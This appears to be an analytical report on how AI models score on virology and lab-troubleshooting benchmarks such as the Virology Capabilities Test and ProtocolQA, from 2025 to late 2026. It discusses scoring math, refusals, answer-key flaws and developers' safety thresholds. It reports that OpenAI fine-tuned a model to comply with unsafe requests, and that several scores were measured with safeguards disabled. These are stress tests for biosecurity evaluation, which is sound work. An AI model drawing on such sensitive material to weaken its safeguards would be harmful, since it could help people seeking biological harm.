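GPT-6 Astra passed OpenAI's thresholds on three other wet-lab tests but not on ProtocolQA, and much of the difference seems to come from how well the experts did. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on ProtocolQA and 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's test of unpublished protocols, while the experts' 80th percentile was 54% on the first and 36.4% on the second. The model's two scores are fairly close, and it missed the first threshold and passed the second mainly because the second group of experts did much worse.

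That is plausible, because a scientist with a PhD has probably carried out many of the common procedures in ProtocolQA and would recognise a gross error in them, but is less likely to know another laboratory's private version of a technique. The two groups of experts were also different people, which may explain some of the gap.

It is still odd that models don't do better, since they have probably read many of these protocols, or similar ones, in training and could in principle notice that a temperature differs from the published one. Such contamination should raise their scores on ProtocolQA more than on tests of unpublished material, but any such effect is too small to show.

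**Refusals.** Safety training explains part of GPT-6 Astra's result. Its unadjusted score was three points below GPT-6 Sol's, and OpenAI found that it refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests. Counting every refusal as a correct answer adds four points, which puts it slightly ahead of GPT-6 Sol but still almost nine points short of the threshold. Refusals therefore account for at most a third of the gap between its unadjusted score and the threshold. The same adjustment added 27 points on the tacit-knowledge test, where questions about creating biological threats give a model much more reason to refuse than ProtocolQA's ordinary protocols do.

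A more direct test of this explanation comes from 2025. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a private version of it to comply with unsafe requests. It also trained the model on expert data about biological risk, added material on debugging protocols after outside reviewers recommended it, and let the model browse the web. The model still scored below the median scientist, so reluctance to answer doesn't explain the shortfall.

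Writing a free-text answer is harder than choosing from a list, which can explain a low score. But the 19 scientists had to write their answers too, so the format can explain why models scored below experts only if it lowers models' scores more than people's. There is some evidence that it doesn't, because models have outscored the experts on TroubleshootingBench, which is also open-ended.

The results for gpt-oss-120b support the same conclusion. It scored below experts on both the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA that Meta used and OpenAI's open-ended version. The two comparisons used different groups of experts and slightly different sets of questions, but the open-ended format can't fully explain the model's shortfall, since it also trailed experts on multiple choice.

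How much the format lowers scores is harder to say. A model that scored 45% would reach about 59% if it could guess blindly among four options on the questions it missed, which gives a rough minimum for the difference. The true difference is probably larger, since seeing the options also helps a model know where to look.

An open-ended test may reward a model for writing more, because a longer answer has more chances to include what the grader is looking for. OpenAI has measured this effect on its tests of medical advice. In its August 2026 update, it deducts between 0.2 points (on one version of its HealthBench test) and 3.9 points (on another) for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. The size of the effect therefore depends on the rubric.

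If ProtocolQA works in the same way, a newer model that writes more concisely could lose marks even if its knowledge hasn't declined. Nobody has shown that this happened. The explanation would also have to account for the scientists' score of 54%, which they presumably reached with short answers rather than long lists of possible causes.

**Flaws in the rubrics.** A faulty answer key would limit everybody's score, as it did on MMLU's virology questions. The rubrics here may be faulty too, because even a scientist at the 80th percentile lost nearly half the marks on errors that OpenAI considers egregious. Either the errors were less obvious than that, or the rubrics exclude some sensible answers. In the transformation example, a candidate might suggest buying new bacteria, which would be reasonable if the protocol hadn't specified 72 °C.

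Recent models' scores are also close together, with GPT-5.6 Sol, its August update, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra (after adjustment) all between 43.5% and 45.4%. This is what one would expect if they had reached a ceiling. But if OpenAI graded the scientists by the same rubrics, bad rubrics alone can't explain a ceiling at 45%, because several of the scientists scored higher. The models are also closely related and may simply have the same weaknesses.

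One way to check would be to look at the questions the models get wrong. If the best scientists answered them correctly, the models are missing something about laboratory work. But if the scientists also got them wrong, and expert reviewers disagreed with the answer key, the threshold would reflect problems with the test more than the models' abilities.

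## The Virology Capabilities Test and its 2025 result

Models were already far ahead of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test when SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published it in April 2025, whereas on ProtocolQA they had only narrowly passed the median scientist by 2026. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the Virology Capabilities Test questions correctly, while virologists averaged 22.1%. According to SecureBio's website for the test, the virologists had internet access and answered questions from their own specialities.

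Specialists got nearly four-fifths of the questions in their own field wrong, partly because of the harsh multi-select scoring and the kind of question SecureBio collected.

### How SecureBio made the questions

SecureBio wanted questions about problems that researchers usually solve by asking a colleague. It recruited virologists by email and at an annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, where staff could explain the project in person. Recruits needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and averaged just under six years. Some had a virology PhD and others were still working towards one.

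SecureBio received more than 500 questions from 68 people, who drew on experiments in their own laboratories. Other virologists reviewed and edited each question, and neither authors nor reviewers knew each other's identity. People without the relevant expertise also tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and SecureBio removed any that they could answer. This process eliminated more than a third of the questions. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

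One sample question on the website shows an electron microscope image of uninfected human cells, most of which contain small dark circles. The candidate has to decide what the circles are. The five statements include claims that they are virus particles from a sample mix-up, bacteria contaminating the cells, or debris left by the staining. A textbook can describe each of these, but researchers learn to tell them apart by looking at many images.

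The questions cover virology methods that could be used for good or harm, along with closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. Laboratories use all the tested techniques every day for legitimate research, so a high score doesn't directly measure how dangerous a model is.

Some of the models' lead over the virologists could come from how the questions were filtered. The web-search step removed questions that somebody could answer by searching, so internet access was probably of limited use to the virologists who later took the test. SecureBio describes no similar step for removing questions that language models found easy. A model that has learned from thousands of papers and forum posts might combine scattered information that a person with a search engine would not find in time. However,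 questions that searching can't answer are also the ones on which a researcher would most want help.

SecureBio does not publish the full question set but shares it on request with organisations that have a track record in biosecurity or AI safety. This restricted access makes contamination less likely than on MMLU. The questions also work in single-choice and open-ended formats, but Ho and Berg note that SecureBio recommends the multi-select format and used it for the experts. They add that some developers' reports call the test VMQA, its earlier name.

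### How many virologists took part

Published accounts differ on the number of virologists involved. SecureBio counts 68 contributors. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, describes a test developed with 57 virologists. OpenAI refers to 36 experts in its account of the human baseline.

| Number | Whom it counts |
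|---|---|
| 68 | People who submitted questions |
| 57 | Virologists who helped to develop the test, possibly those whose questions survived the review |
| 36 | Virologists who sat the test to provide the expert baseline |

The 57 may leave out 11 people whose questions were all discarded. This could easily have happened because SecureBio discarded so many questions, but neither account explains the difference.

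The figure of 36 virologists matters most for the comparison with models. SecureBio's results support that figure, because every percentile on the website corresponds to a whole number of people out of 36. For example, o3's 94% corresponds to 34 virologists and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 81% to 29.

The groups of 36 and 68 people probably overlap, so adding the two numbers would count some people twice. According to AI Frontiers, the experts answered questions they had not helped to write or review. SecureBio would have needed that precaution only if some of them had also worked on the test.

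Other publications give human scores that differ from 22.1%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares its model with an expert score of 21.1%, which may come from the text-only questions. In August 2025, OpenAI reported an average human score of 40% on 350 virology questions from SecureBio. That set seems to be the single-choice version described earlier, on which guessing would earn about 25%, so the higher score doesn't mean that the virologists were better.

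### Raw scores and percentiles

The table shows the results that SecureBio published in 2025. The last column converts each percentile into a number of virologists.

| Model | Score on the whole test | Experts outscored | Out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% | 29 |
| o4-mini | 37.0% | 86% | 31 |
| o1 | 35.4% | 89% | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% | 27 |
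| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.8% | 78% | 28 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 28.3% | 61% | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 18.8% | 47% | 17 |

The date beside Claude 3.5 Sonnet matters because Anthropic released two models under that name. Chow reports in the TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that the June 2024 version scored 26.9%. The October version answered about 22 more questions correctly.

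The raw score and the percentile rank the models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o1 but outscored fewer virologists. This can happen because the raw score covers all 322 questions, while the percentile comes from separate comparisons on each virologist's own set of questions. SecureBio (2025) plotted some of these comparisons in a thread about the results.

An invented example shows how the order can change. Three experts each answer ten different questions, and two models answer all 30.

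| Questions | Expert's marks | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A's ten | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Expert B's ten | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Expert C's ten | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Total out of 30 | | 11 (37%) | 14 (47%) |
| Experts outscored | | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Model Y has the higher total because it did extremely well on expert A's questions, but outscoring expert A counts only once, whatever the margin. Model X narrowly outscored two experts, so it has the higher percentile. Something similar may explain why o1 has a higher percentile than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the difference is only three virologists.

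Percentiles can also change abruptly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered about eight more questions correctly than GPT-4.5 Preview and outscored six more virologists.

GPT-4o's raw score was below the experts' average. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* reported that all but one leading model had outperformed the experts, and GPT-4o is probably the exception. By percentile, though, GPT-4o was about equal to the typical expert. SecureBio puts it at the 47th percentile and AI Frontiers at the 53rd, a difference of two virologists, who may have tied with the model. Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, describes GPT-4o as matching the median virologist. A few high-scoring virologists may have raised the mean above the median, as expert J did in the earlier example.

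OpenAI may have confused the two measures when it set a threshold for the VCT. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI writes that the 78th percentile of the experts scored 30.8%, which it rounds to 31% and uses as an estimate of the 80th percentile. SecureBio's website lists 30.8% and the 78th percentile as the two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI appears to have mistaken the model's results for an expert's, although an expert at the 78th percentile could have had the same score by coincidence.

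If so, the real 80th percentile could be higher or lower than 31%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30.8% on the whole test and outscored 28 virologists on 28 sets of questions, but these results don't show how any particular virologist scored. The exact threshold no longer affects OpenAI's verdict, since GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% and SecureBio had already found that GPT-5.5 outscored all the virologists.

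### What a doubled score means

o3's score is almost exactly twice the experts' average, which makes it tempting to call the model twice as good as an expert. The multi-select format exaggerates the difference.

The earlier calculation for multi-select questions also works in reverse. If mistakes are independent, a score of *S* on questions with *k* statements requires the candidate to judge each statement correctly with probability *p* = *S*^(1/*k*). For questions with five statements, this gives:

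- Experts: 0.221^(1/5) = 0.74
- o3: 0.438^(1/5) = 0.85

The average expert would therefore judge about 74% of individual statements correctly, and o3 about 85%. The result depends on the number of statements:

| Statements per question | Experts | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 81% | 13 points |
| 5 | 74% | 85% | 11 points |
| 7 | 81% | 89% | 8 points |
| 10 | 86% | 92% | 6 points |

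The differences were calculated from the unrounded figures. In every row, o3 judges individual statements correctly at most 1.2 times as often as the experts, even though its score is twice theirs.

The doubling is partly a result of how many statements each question contains. If one candidate is right about 74% of statements and another about 85%, the better candidate would score 1.15 times as much as the other on questions with one statement each. The same two candidates' scores would differ by a factor of about two with five statements per question, and nearly four with ten.

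The ratio of 1.15, by contrast, understates o3's lead, because a coin toss would get half of the statements right. If every answer that isn't known is a random guess, the average expert's 74% corresponds to answering about 48% of the statements without guessing, and o3's 85% corresponds to about 70%, almost one and a half times as many. o3 also makes about 40% fewer mistakes, roughly 15 in every 100 statements compared with the experts' 26.

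The most useful figure depends on what the researcher plans to do with the answer. Someone who can easily check each possible cause may not mind if one in a list of five is wrong. If repeating the experiment takes a month, a completely correct diagnosis matters much more, and o3 gives one about twice as often as the average expert.

All these calculations assume that mistakes are independent, which is unlikely to be quite true. A virologist who misreads an image will probably misjudge several statements about it. Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) provide a way to check how much this matters. In *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, they rescored the results of dental exams at a German university by 41 methods. Eighteen of the questions had five or six true-or-false statements, and the students didn't know how many were true, as on the VCT.

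The students judged 86.1% of those statements correctly. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have got between 41% and 47% of the questions completely right, depending on how many questions had six statements. They actually got 51.2% completely right, so their mistakes were somewhat clustered, perhaps because some questions were harder than others and some students were weaker.

If mistakes on the VCT cluster to a similar degree, the experts' accuracy per statement on five-statement questions would be about 67% to 71% and o3's about 80% to 83%. Data from dental students are only a rough guide to how virologists' mistakes cluster, let alone those of language models. But the correction lowers both figures by a few points and leaves a gap of about 12 or 13 points, so assuming that mistakes are independent doesn't change the comparison much.

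Models also had a smaller lead, or none, on tests in other formats in 2025. AI Frontiers reports that o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, where experts averaged 79%, and that o4-mini scored 34% on BioLP-bench, where experts averaged 38%. The ProtocolQA figures appear to come from the original multiple-choice version. Format isn't the only possible reason for the difference, because these tests cover common techniques, with which scientists have more experience. Still, anyone who had looked only at the VCT in April 2025 would have overestimated models' lead in laboratory troubleshooting generally.

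### Agreement with the answer key

The VCT's answer key is a consensus of a few virologists, so a model might score well by predicting what virologists would agree on, even where they are wrong.

SecureBio accepts the first part of this. It thinks the models' training data represent expert consensus well, and that the results show "the wisdom of the crowd". The staff member who wrote its announcement recalls relying on colleagues' expertise in the same way as a PhD student, showing them pictures of cells and asking what to try next. Some of them had spent twenty years on variations of one technique. A model is trained on the writing of hundreds of such specialists, whereas each virologist in the baseline had to answer alone.

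A simple calculation suggests how large a crowd would be needed to match o3. Suppose three virologists each judge 74% of statements correctly and vote on every statement, with independent mistakes. The majority would be right with probability

0.74³ + 3 × 0.74² × 0.26 = 0.83

and would get full credit on about 40% of five-statement questions. Five virologists would be right about 89% of statements and 54% of questions. With its score of 43.8%, o3 did slightly better than three average virologists would do by voting.

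Real virologists would probably gain less from a vote, because they learn from the same textbooks and share some misconceptions. But they might gain more from a discussion, where one person can point out something in an image that the others missed. The group study for which Open Philanthropy recommended a grant in March 2025 would be a better test than this calculation.

A tool that reliably finds the consensus of specialists would be very useful for most practical purposes, since few researchers can easily consult a panel of them. The objection matters more where the consensus is wrong. If the reviewers shared a misconception, a model that had picked it up from the literature would score higher on that question than a virologist who knew better.

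Two features of the test make such cases less likely. The contributors based their questions on their own experiments, so many of them presumably knew what had solved the problem. Review was also double-blind, so reviewers had no particular reason to defer to a question's author. But peer review can't establish the cause of a failed experiment as firmly as repeating the experiment would.

SecureBio also noticed a few cases in which models' answers consistently differed from the answer key. These may reflect a mistake shared by the models or an error in the key. The multi-select format also amplifies the effect of rare errors in the key. If the key were wrong on one statement in 50, nearly 10% of five-statement questions would contain at least one error.

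Errors of this kind would lower everyone's score without explaining the models' lead. If a tenth of the questions had faulty answer keys that nobody matched, the experts would have scored 24.6% and o3 48.7% on the sound questions, and the ratio between their scores would be the same. Errors could explain the lead only if models matched the faulty answers much more often than virologists did.

The maximum achievable score on the VCT is uncertain. Anthropic described the test as saturated in its report on the Claude 4 models because models had exceeded the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The best score at the time was o3's 43.8%, and they considered it implausible that half the questions were faulty after such an extensive review. They accepted that the questions are specialised enough to approach the limits of expert consensus. Models have since scored in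 the fifties, which supports their view that there was still room for improvement.

### Effort, experience and the small sample

Tired or hurried virologists could easily have made enough careless mistakes to lower their score substantially. If more careful experts had judged 79% of statements correctly instead of 74%, their score on five-statement questions would have been 31% instead of 22%. To match o3, however, they would have had to judge 85% of statements correctly, which means avoiding more than two-fifths of their mistakes through greater care alone.

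SecureBio's design limited the problem somewhat, because each virologist took only part of the test and answered questions in areas of professional interest. Poor effort by some virologists also affects o3's percentile less than it affects the virologists' mean score. Only two of the 36 virologists matched or beat o3, so even if a third had hardly tried, o3 would still have outscored nearly all of the others.

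The percentiles are imprecise because the sample included only 36 virologists. If they had been a random sample of the profession, the result would be compatible with o3 outscoring between about 81% and 99% of virologists on questions matched in the same way. Even 81% is well above half, so the small sample doesn't undermine the conclusion that o3 did better than a typical participant. But small differences between models, such as the three-virologist gap between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

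The effect of SecureBio's recruitment method is harder to correct for. SecureBio recruited virologists who were willing to take part and required at least one year of graduate research. They averaged just under six years' experience, which made them closer to early-career researchers than to heads of laboratories. A group with twenty years' experience might have scored higher, though senior scientists often spend less time at the bench and might have forgotten some details.

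The virologists also declared their own specialities, so any who overstated their expertise would have received questions outside it and lowered the expert baseline. But asking all 36 to answer every question would have been less fair to them and made the models look even better.

The test may also leave out part of what makes an experienced colleague useful. Cai points out that it consists of single questions with no further conversation. A colleague who heard about a failed experiment would probably ask what the control looked like, or when somebody last replaced a reagent, before suggesting a cause. On the VCT, the question's author has already decided which details the candidate needs. Experts might be better or worse than models at asking for those details, and the scores don't show which.

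It is less clear that the multi-select format itself favours models, since they scored lower on it than on the other formats. Virologists may have found it harder too, and a fair comparison would need the same people to take the test in more than one format.

None of these objections seems large enough to explain the whole result. Together, the problems they raise could have lowered the expert average by several points, but the typical virologist would match o3 only if they all worked in the same direction and were close to their maximum plausible size. They could much more easily change the result for GPT-4o, which scored near the expert median.

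### Reactions in 2025

SecureBio concluded that models could already give troubleshooting advice that normally requires years of training, and that this was equally true for benign methods and for those of most concern. It recommended that public models not give expert guidance on the methods most likely to enable mass harm, but that legitimate researchers and institutions keep access to that guidance.

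One objection is that a novice wouldn't know enough to ask a VCT question. SecureBio partly agrees, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a novice to the point where an experiment fails, and that the VCT covers the failures virologists think are hardest to get past without help.

SecureBio asked some of the virologists who took part whether a model that matched their own performance would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. All of those asked said they did not use language models in their work.

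The researchers had sent their results to the main AI companies some months before publication, and Chow reports how the companies responded. OpenAI said it had added safeguards against biological risks to o3 and o4-mini, which it released the week before the article appeared. The safeguards flagged and blocked 98.7% of unsafe conversations about biology in a thousand hours of adversarial testing. Anthropic had included VCT results in its recent system cards but proposed no specific measures in response. Google declined to comment.

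xAI had published a draft framework in February that acknowledged the research and listed safeguards that the company would "potentially utilize". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter went further and reported that xAI had added new safeguards as a result of the work.

Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told Chow that the results made him "a little nervous", because lack of expertise was a major reason past attempts to make biological weapons failed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said it would be reckless for companies not to have good safeguards within six months. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security saw benefits for scientists in countries that lack this expertise, but he didn't think voluntary action by companies was enough and wanted the law to require evaluation of new models before release. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short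 post about the test, also supports earlier evaluation, because models had passed the experts some time before anyone knew.

Hendrycks and Hiscott estimated in AI Frontiers that a few hundred virologists come from top programmes, while hundreds of millions of people use language models. They concluded that giving those users the virologists' skills would raise the risk of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude. That follows only if a lack of expertise is the main thing stopping people from releasing a virus. Hendrycks and Hiscott concede that no freely available model could yet create and release a lethal virus by itself for a user with no expertise.

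They also criticised companies for setting their thresholds of concern too high, since a real virologist could do serious harm and still score below them. For example, OpenAI now uses a threshold of 31% for the VCT, which is above the average expert score of 22.1%.

Ho and Berg were more cautious when they reviewed companies' biological evaluations in June 2025. They found the VCT substantially more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP because its questions concern practical knowledge relevant to animal viruses. They thought the result made it more credible that models could help an amateur, but they remained sceptical about drawing that conclusion from written tests in this or similar formats. They also thought the companies' evaluations as a whole did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

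In *SecureBio AI*, a review of SecureBio's work in 2025, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report that participants in a US House committee hearing on AI and biology referred to the VCT throughout. They describe the relationship between benchmark scores and real-world risk as an open question, and make it one of SecureBio's priorities for 2026.

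## Virology scores from 2025 to late 2026

In April 2025, o3 outscored 34 of the 36 virologists who had taken the VCT. A year later, two models had outscored all 36. According to SecureBio, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in early April 2026, and it answered 52.0% of the questions correctly, more than any model SecureBio had tested before. Gemini 3.1 Pro must have scored lower, but it still outscored each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered.

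If the virologists had been a random sample of their profession, this result would be consistent with up to about 10% of all virologists matching GPT-5.5. Further improvement could still raise the raw score, since GPT-5.5 missed nearly half of the questions, but not the percentile, which is already at its maximum.

### Scores after o3

SecureBio has continued to test OpenAI's models. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the model, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026. Most other scores come from the developers. Anthropic reports them in the system cards for its Claude models. xAI, which became SpaceXAI in 2026, reports them for its Grok models in the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, uses the score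 for Claude Opus 4.5 as the headline figure in *Biological weapons development*.

| Date | Model | Score | Source | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio | Whole test |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 | 61% | xAI | Text-only questions, safeguards off |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | TakeOverBench | Whole test |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 54% | xAI | Safeguards off |
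| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | SecureBio | Biology filter off, no refusals |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% | SecureBio | Without OpenAI's Codex software |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | Anthropic | Older test code |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | Anthropic | Older test code, tool errors corrected |
| By July 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | Anthropic | Older test code |
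| By July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 56% or 59% | Anthropic | Older or revised test code |
| Mid-2026 | Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | xAI | Safeguards off |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 59% or 55% | Anthropic | Older or revised test code |
| After July 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | SpaceXAI | Safeguards off |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 55.78% or 63.11% | OpenAI | Refusals count as wrong or as correct |
| August to November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic | Revised test code |

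Every model in the table except o3 scored at least twice the virologists' average of 22.1%, and o3 fell just short of double. The ranking of the models is much less certain, because nearly every developer ran the test differently.

### Why the figures do not line up

OpenAI alone has used two versions of the test. The August 2025 version had 350 questions, apparently single-choice, on which people averaged 40%. The version in OpenAI's later system cards has 322 multi-select questions, on which virologists averaged 22.1%. Guessing can explain nearly all of the difference between the two averages. If the single-choice questions had four options, someone who knew 20% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 40% on average (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40).

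The same correction turns o3's single-choice score of 59% into 45%, close to the 43.8% that SecureBio measured with multi-select scoring. The close match is partly luck, since o1 also scored 59% on the single-choice version but only 35% on the multi-select version. Still, anyone who compared o3's 59% from 2025 with GPT-6 Astra's 56% from 2026 would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's models had become worse at virology.

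Anthropic kept the questions but revised its test code, so that newer models could use their settings for how long to think. It reports both results for two models:

| Model | Older code | Revised code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |

Opus 5 lost the equivalent of 13 questions and Mythos 5 gained about 10, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, though the revised order fits its other results better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. But if new code can move a score by four points, a gap of two or three points between Claude models is no evidence that one knows more virology.

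Small gaps are also weak evidence because SecureBio's margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5 covers only the variation between runs. As with ProtocolQA, the choice of questions adds more uncertainty, with a standard error of about 2.8 points for a score near 55%.

GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% on the VCT, or 63.11% in OpenAI's adjusted score, which counts refusals as correct. The difference implies that it refused about 7% of the questions, or 24 of them. Excluding those questions, as SecureBio does, would give a score of 60% (55.78/92.67). GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions when SecureBio tested it, so its score in that test doesn't depend on how refusals are counted.

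Anthropic runs some of its automated tests on a helpful-only model to avoid most refusals. For Mythos 5.1, the helpful-only model was an earlier version than the released one, and it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of hazardous biology tasks. The published 58% may therefore be slightly below what the model could do.

### The Grok scores

Grok's scores are the hardest to compare with the others. In November 2025, xAI reported scores of 60% for Grok 4 and 61% for Grok 4.1 on text-only questions. Five months later, it reported 55% for Grok 4 and 54% for Grok 4.20, and did not mention limiting the test to text-only questions.

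Perhaps xAI was still using only the text questions and had changed something else. Adding the image questions would be a more obvious explanation, but Grok 4 would then have had to answer about 53% of them correctly for its average to fall from 60% to 55%. It scored only 29% on FigQA, the part of LAB-Bench that tests whether a model can read scientific figures, while people score 77%. Grok 4.20 then scored 66% on FigQA, but its VCT score fell by a point. If two-thirds of xAI's questions had included images, such a large improvement in reading figures should have helped.

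The answer format may also explain xAI's high scores. xAI describes the VCT as a multiple-choice test but doesn't mention multi-select scoring. On the single-choice version, o3 scored 59% in 2025, about the same as xAI's first figure for Grok 4. If xAI used that version, its scores would be unremarkable, and the 22% human baseline it prints beside them would come from a much harder format. The model cards don't contain enough information to determine which version xAI used.

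Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 scored higher still, but their results on another test are a reason for caution. Both model cards include an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, on which Grok 4.5 scored 87.0% and Grok 4.6 scored 79.6%. On OpenAI's open-ended version, its best models score about 45% and a scientist at the 80th percentile scores 54%. It seems much more likely that SpaceXAI's questions or grading are easier than that Grok 4.5 is nearly twice as good as OpenAI's models at finding errors in protocols.

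The VCT has no grader who could be lenient, so this comparison shows only that SpaceXAI's scores can differ greatly from other developers' on a test with nearly the same name. SpaceXAI also reports that Grok 4.6 scored 47.8% on "Biosecurity VCT", a separate internal test. Until SecureBio or another outside tester publishes a score for Grok 4.6 under its usual conditions, the 67.4% score is weak evidence that Grok leads in virology.

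### Why the leading scores are so close together

The best models of 2026, excluding Grok, scored between 52% and 59%. This could mean that progress has slowed, that all-or-nothing scoring lowers the models' scores, that errors in the answer key limit how high anyone can score, or that models can't read the images.

Progress slowed in 2025, but OpenAI's scores, which form the longest series, show no sign of a further slowdown in 2026. They rose from 35.4% with o1 in December 2024 to 43.8% with o3 in April 2025, about two points a month. Over the next year they rose to 52.0% with GPT-5.5, or 0.7 points a month. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then GPT-6 Astra, the pace was between 0.7 and 0.8 points a month, and faster if GPT-6 Astra's refusals are excluded.

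At that pace, models released within six months of each other would differ by only four or five points, so much of the apparent clustering comes from looking at a short period.

Anthropic's scores are harder to explain in this way. From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, they fell from 57% to 56% on the older code and from 59% to 58% on the revised code. Yet Anthropic found significant gains between the two models across its chemical and biological evaluations overall. Either the gains were in skills that the VCT doesn't test, or the VCT has become less able to detect them.

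For OpenAI's next model, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes across its biology tests and no "distinct step change". Slow progress could explain this, as could tests that leave little room for higher scores. SecureBio's earlier results slightly favour the second explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol gained about nine points over GPT-5.5 on an open-ended test of rare biological knowledge but only about two on the VCT.

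**All-or-nothing scoring.** Multi-select scoring explains why scores are far below 100%, but it can't easily explain why they are close together. On five-statement questions with independent mistakes, a score of 52% corresponds to judging 88% of statements correctly, and a score of 59% to judging 90% correctly. At this level, small improvements have a large effect:

| Statements judged correctly | Full-credit score | Gain from one more point of accuracy |
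|---|---|---|
| 74% (average virologist) | 22% | 1.5 points |
| 85% (o3) | 44% | 2.7 points |
| 90% (best Claude models) | 59% | 3.4 points |

The scoring therefore widens the gaps between the best models compared with their accuracy on individual statements, so if their scores are still close, their accuracy must be very close.

Errors in the answer key could limit everyone to about 60% only if 40% of the questions, or 129, had a wrong answer that no model matched. On five-statement questions, this would happen if the key were wrong about one statement in ten. An error rate that high is hard to believe after double-blind review, although the experts who checked MMLU's virology questions found faults in more than half of them.

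A lower error rate is more plausible and would still matter. If the answer key were wrong about one statement in 20, the highest achievable score would be about 77%. A model that scored 59% would then have correctly answered about 76% of the questions with an accurate key. Measured progress would slow as models approached that limit, but it would not stop.

Grok 4.6's score would rule out a limit of 60% if SpaceXAI had used the same questions and scoring as everyone else. GPT-6 Astra already reaches that limit when refusals are excluded, and it is unlikely to have answered every sound question correctly. The answer key could be slowing progress, but it probably hasn't stopped it.

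Images accompany 221 of the VCT's 322 questions, so a model that reads images badly will score low however much it knows. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT and somewhat higher, 56.2% and 64.7%, on two text-only tests that SecureBio modelled on it. Those tests cover different subjects, so the images may not be the reason for the difference.

Images could easily lower a model's overall VCT score by eight points. If GPT-5.5 answered 60% of the text-only questions correctly, it must have answered about 48% of the image questions correctly to reach its overall score. Raising the second figure to 60% would add eight points to that score.

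It is less clear that the images explain the clustering of scores, because that would require models to have stopped getting better at reading images. SecureBio's staff gave GPT-5.5 two figures from an unpublished study, and it interpreted them correctly and more completely than GPT-5.4 had. But telling a virus particle from a staining artefact is a different task from interpreting a paper's figure, and models may have far fewer labelled examples of it to learn from.

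### What would settle it

SecureBio probably already has much of the necessary data, since it runs each model at least ten times and plots scores for the text-only questions separately.

| Explanation | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Errors in the key | Models from different developers give the same "wrong" answer in nearly every run, and new virologists who don't know the key agree with them |
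| All-or-nothing scoring | Models judge more statements correctly than before but concentrate the remaining mistakes on different questions, so few extra questions are completely right |
| Image questions | Scores rise on the 101 text-only questions but not on the other 221, and written descriptions of the images raise the score |
| Slower progress | Scores also level off on new questions with carefully checked keys, with and without images |

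The repeated runs are particularly useful for finding questions whose answer key may be wrong. If a model matches the key in six runs out of ten, the key can't be what makes it fail in the other four. A question is a much better candidate for review if every leading model misses it every time by choosing the same statements. Reviewers should also check some questions that the models answer correctly. Otherwise they would correct only errors that lower the models' scores, and scores would rise partly because of how the reviewers chose the questions.

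The clustering seems to come mostly from slow, steady progress and from differences between testers that are as large as the differences between models. Errors in the answer key and difficult images probably add to it. There is little reason to think that models have reached the limit of what the VCT can measure.

### The VCT as a safety threshold

Developers also use VCT scores to help decide which safeguards a model needs, and they disagree widely about what score should cause concern. Anthropic considers a score notable if it is at least 22.1%, the virologists' average. OpenAI uses 31%. SpaceXAI also uses the VCT to test for a safety threshold, but it judged Grok 4.6, which scored 67.4%, to be below its thresholds for hazardous knowledge.

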